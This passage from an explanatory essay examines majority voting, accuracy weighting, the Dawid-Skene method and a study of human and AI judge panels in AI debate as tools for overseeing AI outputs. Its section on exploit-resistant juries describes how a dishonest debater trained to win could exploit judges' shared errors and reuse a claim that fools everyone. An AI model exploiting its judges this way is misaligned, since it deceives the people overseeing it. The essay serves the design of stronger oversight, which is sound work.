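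Voting can also magnify a shared bias. In the detective-story debates run by Liu and colleagues, 67% of judges chose the first speaker when it used a persuasive style, compared with 50% when the second speaker used that style. If seven jurors voted independently at those rates, the majority would choose the first speaker 83% and 50% of the time, respectively, so the style would shift the jury's verdict about twice as much as it shifted one person's.

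### Repeating each step of a long argument

Voting is most useful when each judgement is easy and mistakes are mostly lapses of attention. A person who checks each of 20 steps with 98% accuracy has about a 67% chance of getting them all right. If three people check every step and the majority decides, each step is right with probability

0.98³ + 3 × 0.98² × 0.02 ≈ 99.88%,

and the chance that all 20 are right rises to about 98%. The developer needs fewer than the 60 judgements this seems to require. A third person matters only when the first two disagree, which happens on about 4% of steps, so 41 judgements are enough on average.

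If half of each person's mistakes are ones that everybody makes, checking every step three times raises the chance of a perfect result only to about 81%. The extra judges remove individual lapses but not shared errors, so beyond this point the money would be better spent on making the steps clearer or finding people who don't share the misconception.

In a 2016 essay, *Reliability amplification*, Christiano proposed repeating judgements like this for AI systems, as a companion to iterated amplification. If an answer depends on ten decisions that each fail 1% of the time, the answer fails almost 10% of the time, and several rounds of splitting could make failure nearly certain. Settling each decision by a majority of three independent attempts cuts the failure rate to about 0.03% per decision and about 0.3% for the whole answer.

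Majority voting works easily for yes-or-no answers. Three attempts at an essay will all be different, so there is no majority unless someone divides the essay into small choices. Voting also requires the attempts to fail independently, but three copies of one model will usually share any mistake that comes from what the model has learned.

### How much weight to give a better judge

A simple majority vote counts every judge equally, which wastes information when some judges are known to be more accurate. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. If a judge who is right with probability p then votes for A, A becomes p ÷ (1 − p) times as likely to be correct as B. This ratio is 4 for a judge who is right 80% of the time and about 1.86 for one who is right 65% of the time.

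If mistakes are independent, the ratios for all the votes on each side can be multiplied together, and the side with the larger product is more likely to be right. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each judge's vote should have the weight

w = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)].

This weight is 1.39 for the 80% judge and 0.62 for a 65% judge. She outweighs two 65% judges, who total 1.24, but not three, who total 1.86. When she disagrees with two of them, she is right about 54% of the time, and when she disagrees with three, about 38%. Someone who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong has a negative weight, because their answer is evidence for the opposite one.

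A panel with equal votes can be less accurate than its best judge. If the 80% judge sits with two 65% judges and each has one vote, the majority is right only 78.7% of the time. With the correct weights, she always decides, so the panel is right 80% of the time. Adding a third 65% judge to the weighted panel raises its accuracy to 82.1%, because the three can overrule her when they all agree.

The weights can also vary from one verdict to the next. AISI lists two versions as open research questions: giving less weight to verdicts a rater is unsure about, and giving less weight to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. A rater who is right 80% of the time overall might be right 95% of the time when she says she is sure and 60% when she says she isn't. The formula would give her confident verdicts about seven times the weight of her doubtful ones.

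### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

To set these weights, a developer needs to know how accurate each judge is, and for the outputs that matter most there may be no answer key. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating judges' error rates from their verdicts alone. They applied it to doctors who had each assessed the same patients. The method goes round in a loop:

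1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each judge's verdicts with the provisional answers to estimate how often that judge makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use those estimates to weight the judges' verdicts and work out how likely each answer is.
4. Go back to step 2 with the improved answers, and stop when the estimates no longer change.

It may seem impossible to learn about accuracy from agreement, but a simple case with three judges shows why it can work. Suppose their mistakes are independent and each is equally accurate whichever of the two answers is correct. Let sᵢⱼ be twice the rate at which judges i and j agree, minus 1. This equals (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1), so

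(2p₁ − 1)² = s₁₂ × s₁₃ ÷ s₂₃.

If judge 1 agrees with each of the others 59% of the time, and they agree with each other 54.5% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.18 × 0.18 ÷ 0.09 = 0.36. So 2p₁ − 1 is 0.6 and judge 1 is right 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 65% for the other two. (The numbers fit equally well if the judges are right 20%, 35% and 35% of the time, so the developer has to assume that most judges do better than chance.)

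This method fails when judges share errors. Suppose the two weaker judges learned the same misconception, so that they are both right on 60% of the items, both wrong on 30%, and disagree on the other 10%. Each is still right 65% of the time and still agrees with judge 1 on 59% of the items, but they now agree with each other on 90%. The formula then estimates their accuracy at about 95% and judge 1's at 60%.

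The developer would then follow the pair whenever they agree. The combined verdict would be right 68% of the time, compared with 80% for the judge whom the method rated worst. Such a method might have rated Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers as excellent judges because they agreed well with one another, even though they missed most of the errors in authoritative prose.

More elaborate versions allow for groups of judges who make the same mistakes, but without outside information they can't distinguish a group that shares a misconception from one that agrees because it is right. Including some items with known answers would expose the misconception if any of those items involved it.

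### Voting and discussion after a debate

Until recently, hardly anyone had tested panels of human judges in AI debates. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did so with 507 people from Prolific in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The paper extends one accepted at the NeurIPS conference. The debate questions covered ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, including controlled nuclear fusion, images of black holes, supersonic aircraft and lab-grown embryo models.

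Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that people have built supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people who chose the true statement and people who chose the false one. Participants then chose between two more specific claims, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research into them and concluded they were not viable. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and weren't allowed to look anything up.

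In the debate groups, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. In the consultancy group, one copy argued for a single claim, which could be right or wrong, and the participant could question it. Afterwards participants chose again. Some then discussed the question for three to ten minutes in an online chat of two to four people, with a researcher present to keep the conversation going. Others held a written discussion with two AI models, each assigned to one of the claims.

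| Procedure | Right before | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
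| Debate, vote of three weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Only the plain debate and the two kinds of voting produced statistically significant gains (p = 0.028 for each).

Debate and consultancy corrected about the same share of participants, 21% and 20%, but debate led 4% to abandon a right answer, compared with 23% for consultancy. Consultancy also raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73, although accuracy fell slightly. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern among people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19, so protecting judges who are already right may be one of debate's more dependable benefits. But the debate group happened to start well below the consultancy group, and the gap between their final accuracies is small enough to be due to chance.

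#### What the votes added

The voting results come from a reanalysis of individuals' existing answers, not from actual group votes. The researchers used the three experiments that asked people about the same claim before and after a debate. They sorted 216 people who had read a debate into 72 groups of three, whose members had all read the same debate. From the answers people gave before any discussion, they calculated what each group would have decided by majority vote and by a vote weighted by members' confidence.

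The gain from 45.8% to 65.3% therefore includes the effects of both the debate and the voting. Among the same 216 people, about 20% switched to the right answer after the debate and 7% switched away from it, a net gain of 13 points before anyone combined their answers.

Across the three experiments, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. By Condorcet's formula, a majority of three independent judges at that level would be right about 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. Weighting also had only a small advantage over a simple majority, with two more correct groups out of 72.

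Weighting votes by confidence can help only if confident people are right more often, and in this experiment they were. Debate and discussion participants were right 61% of the time overall, while those with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time. Liu and colleagues found no such relation in their detective stories, where the most confident judges were right less than half the time. This may be because some participants in Carro's study knew something about fusion or black holes, while nobody could have had prior knowledge of a fictional theft. Before weighting votes by confidence, a developer would need to check that more confident judges are more accurate on its own kind of question.

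Voting did little to correct misconceptions that most of a group shared. When most members began with the false general belief, the weighted vote was right 44% of the time after the debate, up from 19%. When most began with the true belief, it was right 86% of the time. Debate moved both kinds of group towards the right answer.

#### What the discussion added

The discussion between people changed few minds. About 5% of participants switched to the right answer and about 6% switched away from it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Talking to the two AI models raised confidence by the same amount, and the small gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

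*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* cites an experiment by Navajas and colleagues (2018) in which one minute of discussion in small groups made the combined answers more accurate. In Carro's study, the participants had all just read the same debate, so they may have had little new to tell one another. The superforecasters' teams worked together for months and could look for information between conversations.

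Discussion may also make later voting less useful. Judges who have persuaded one another no longer make independent mistakes, and if they all become more confident, their confidence is a weaker guide to who is right. Collecting votes before the discussion as well would take little extra work and would let a developer compare them with the later votes.

The questions in this study were simple in structure and had only two possible answers. The researchers wrote the claims using sources such as NASA, and no subject specialist checked them. At least one of the general statements, that 3D printing has enabled people to make human organs, seems open to dispute. The answer key marks it as true, but that depends a good deal on what counts as an organ. The researchers also formed the voting groups afterwards, so the result needs repeating with panels chosen in advance.

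### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues ran more than 40 further experiments with AI models as the judges. The models were often right even before a debate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79% after a debate, while GPT-5.2's rose from 85% to 90%. To create disagreement, the researchers told some judges to hold the true general belief and others the false one, and formed panels of three or seven judges in which one side had a majority of one.

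Panels of seven judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. A weighted vote was right 62.1% of the time with seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and 55.3% with three. This is little evidence about panel size in ordinary use, because half of the panels had a majority instructed to believe something false. Most judges followed their instructions, so accuracy was bound to be near 50%. The result does confirm that a vote preserves an error most of the panel shares.

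Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in mixed panels of seven judges, drawn at random from five different models. It slightly lowered accuracy in panels of seven identical copies, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, and most of that loss came from panels that had started with a majority for the true belief.

The main cause seems to be conformity. In discussions among three copies, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the rules required a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. The researchers also compared minority judges who were right with those who were wrong:

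| Panel | Minority judge was right and gave up the right answer | Minority judge was wrong and adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges drawn from five models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges drawn from five models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may be more persuasive than right ones when the judges are identical. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference was not significant after they adjusted for each side's confidence. The reversal in the mixed panels of seven is much clearer.

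Diversity may not be the reason for the improvement, though. The mixed panels also had varied demographic descriptions, such as a religion and a political party, and the researchers can't separate the effect of these from that of using different models. When none of the models had been told what to believe, all four of the other models in the mixed panels were more accurate after a debate than Claude Sonnet 4, so some of the improvement could reflect better judges. The researchers didn't test voting in mixed panels, the combination that the jury theorem would support.

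### Juries that are harder to exploit

The discussion so far treats judges' mistakes as constant, but training an AI to win debates rewards it for exploiting them. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argues on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

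Suppose a dishonest debater can steer the discussion towards any of 1,000 false claims, and each judge would wrongly accept 100 of them. If the judges' errors are independent, a majority vote of three judges would accept about 28 of the claims, and a majority vote of seven about 3. An argument that exploits one judge's respect for technical language would fail to persuade most of the others.

But a well-trained debater may need only one winning claim, which it would keep using. If ten of the claims fool everybody, they will fool a larger jury too. A jury's resistance to exploitation should therefore be measured by its accuracy on the worst claims a debater can reach, not by its average accuracy. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this, since their debaters argued for fixed claims and had not trained against the judges.

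Choosing judges who make different mistakes can improve a majority vote even if some of them are less accurate individually. If three specialists are each right 80% of the time but make exactly the same mistakes, their majority is also right 80% of the time. Replacing two of them with outsiders who are each right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, raises the majority's accuracy to 82.6%. If the outsiders are right only 65% of the time, the majority does slightly worse than the specialists.

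It is harder to say which differences between people lead to different mistakes. Liu and colleagues grouped judges by the main basis they gave for their verdict, and people in every group were susceptible to the persuasive styles. A jury that combined someone who looks for physical clues with someone who relies on another kind of evidence might therefore be no better at resisting a long-winded argument. Differences in age, politics or profession might not be enough either, so a developer would have to test jurors on outputs with known faults and measure how much their mistakes overlap.

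### One expert or a crowd for the same money

A fair comparison would give a specialist and a crowd the same budget and the same AI outputs. None of the experiments described here did that, but some of their figures allow rough estimates.

On Condorcet's assumptions, a majority vote of seven people who are each right 65% of the time is about as accurate as one specialist who is right 80% of the time, so she is worth seven times what each of them is paid. If she costs ten times as much, the crowd is the better choice. But if they share the blind spot in the earlier example, no crowd of them could be more accurate than she is, and she would be worth almost any price if she made different mistakes.

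A crowd of inexperienced readers would do poorly at detecting AI-written text. Those in Russell and colleagues' study labelled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written. They were right slightly more than half the time overall, but because both rates are above 50%, a majority vote among many such readers would label nearly everything AI-written. A developer could correct for this by requiring about 54.5% of the votes, but even if the readers' mistakes were independent, it would take roughly a thousand of them to match one person who often used AI models for writing.

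Crowds do better at fact-checking. In Jain and colleagues' study, voting raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, but individual raters gained 7.6 points after checking many more sentences. Keeping the same raters long enough to improve may therefore be cheaper than paying several new raters to check every sentence. A developer could still have the practised raters vote on the hardest sentences.

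For many tasks, the best use of a limited budget is probably to let a crowd decide most items and have a specialist settle the ones on which the crowd is split. The specialist should also recheck a random sample of the items on which the crowd agreed, because a shared mistake looks the same as a correct consensus. If the specialist overturned 15 out of 100 such verdicts, the developer would have good reason to look for what those 15 had in common before paying for more votes.
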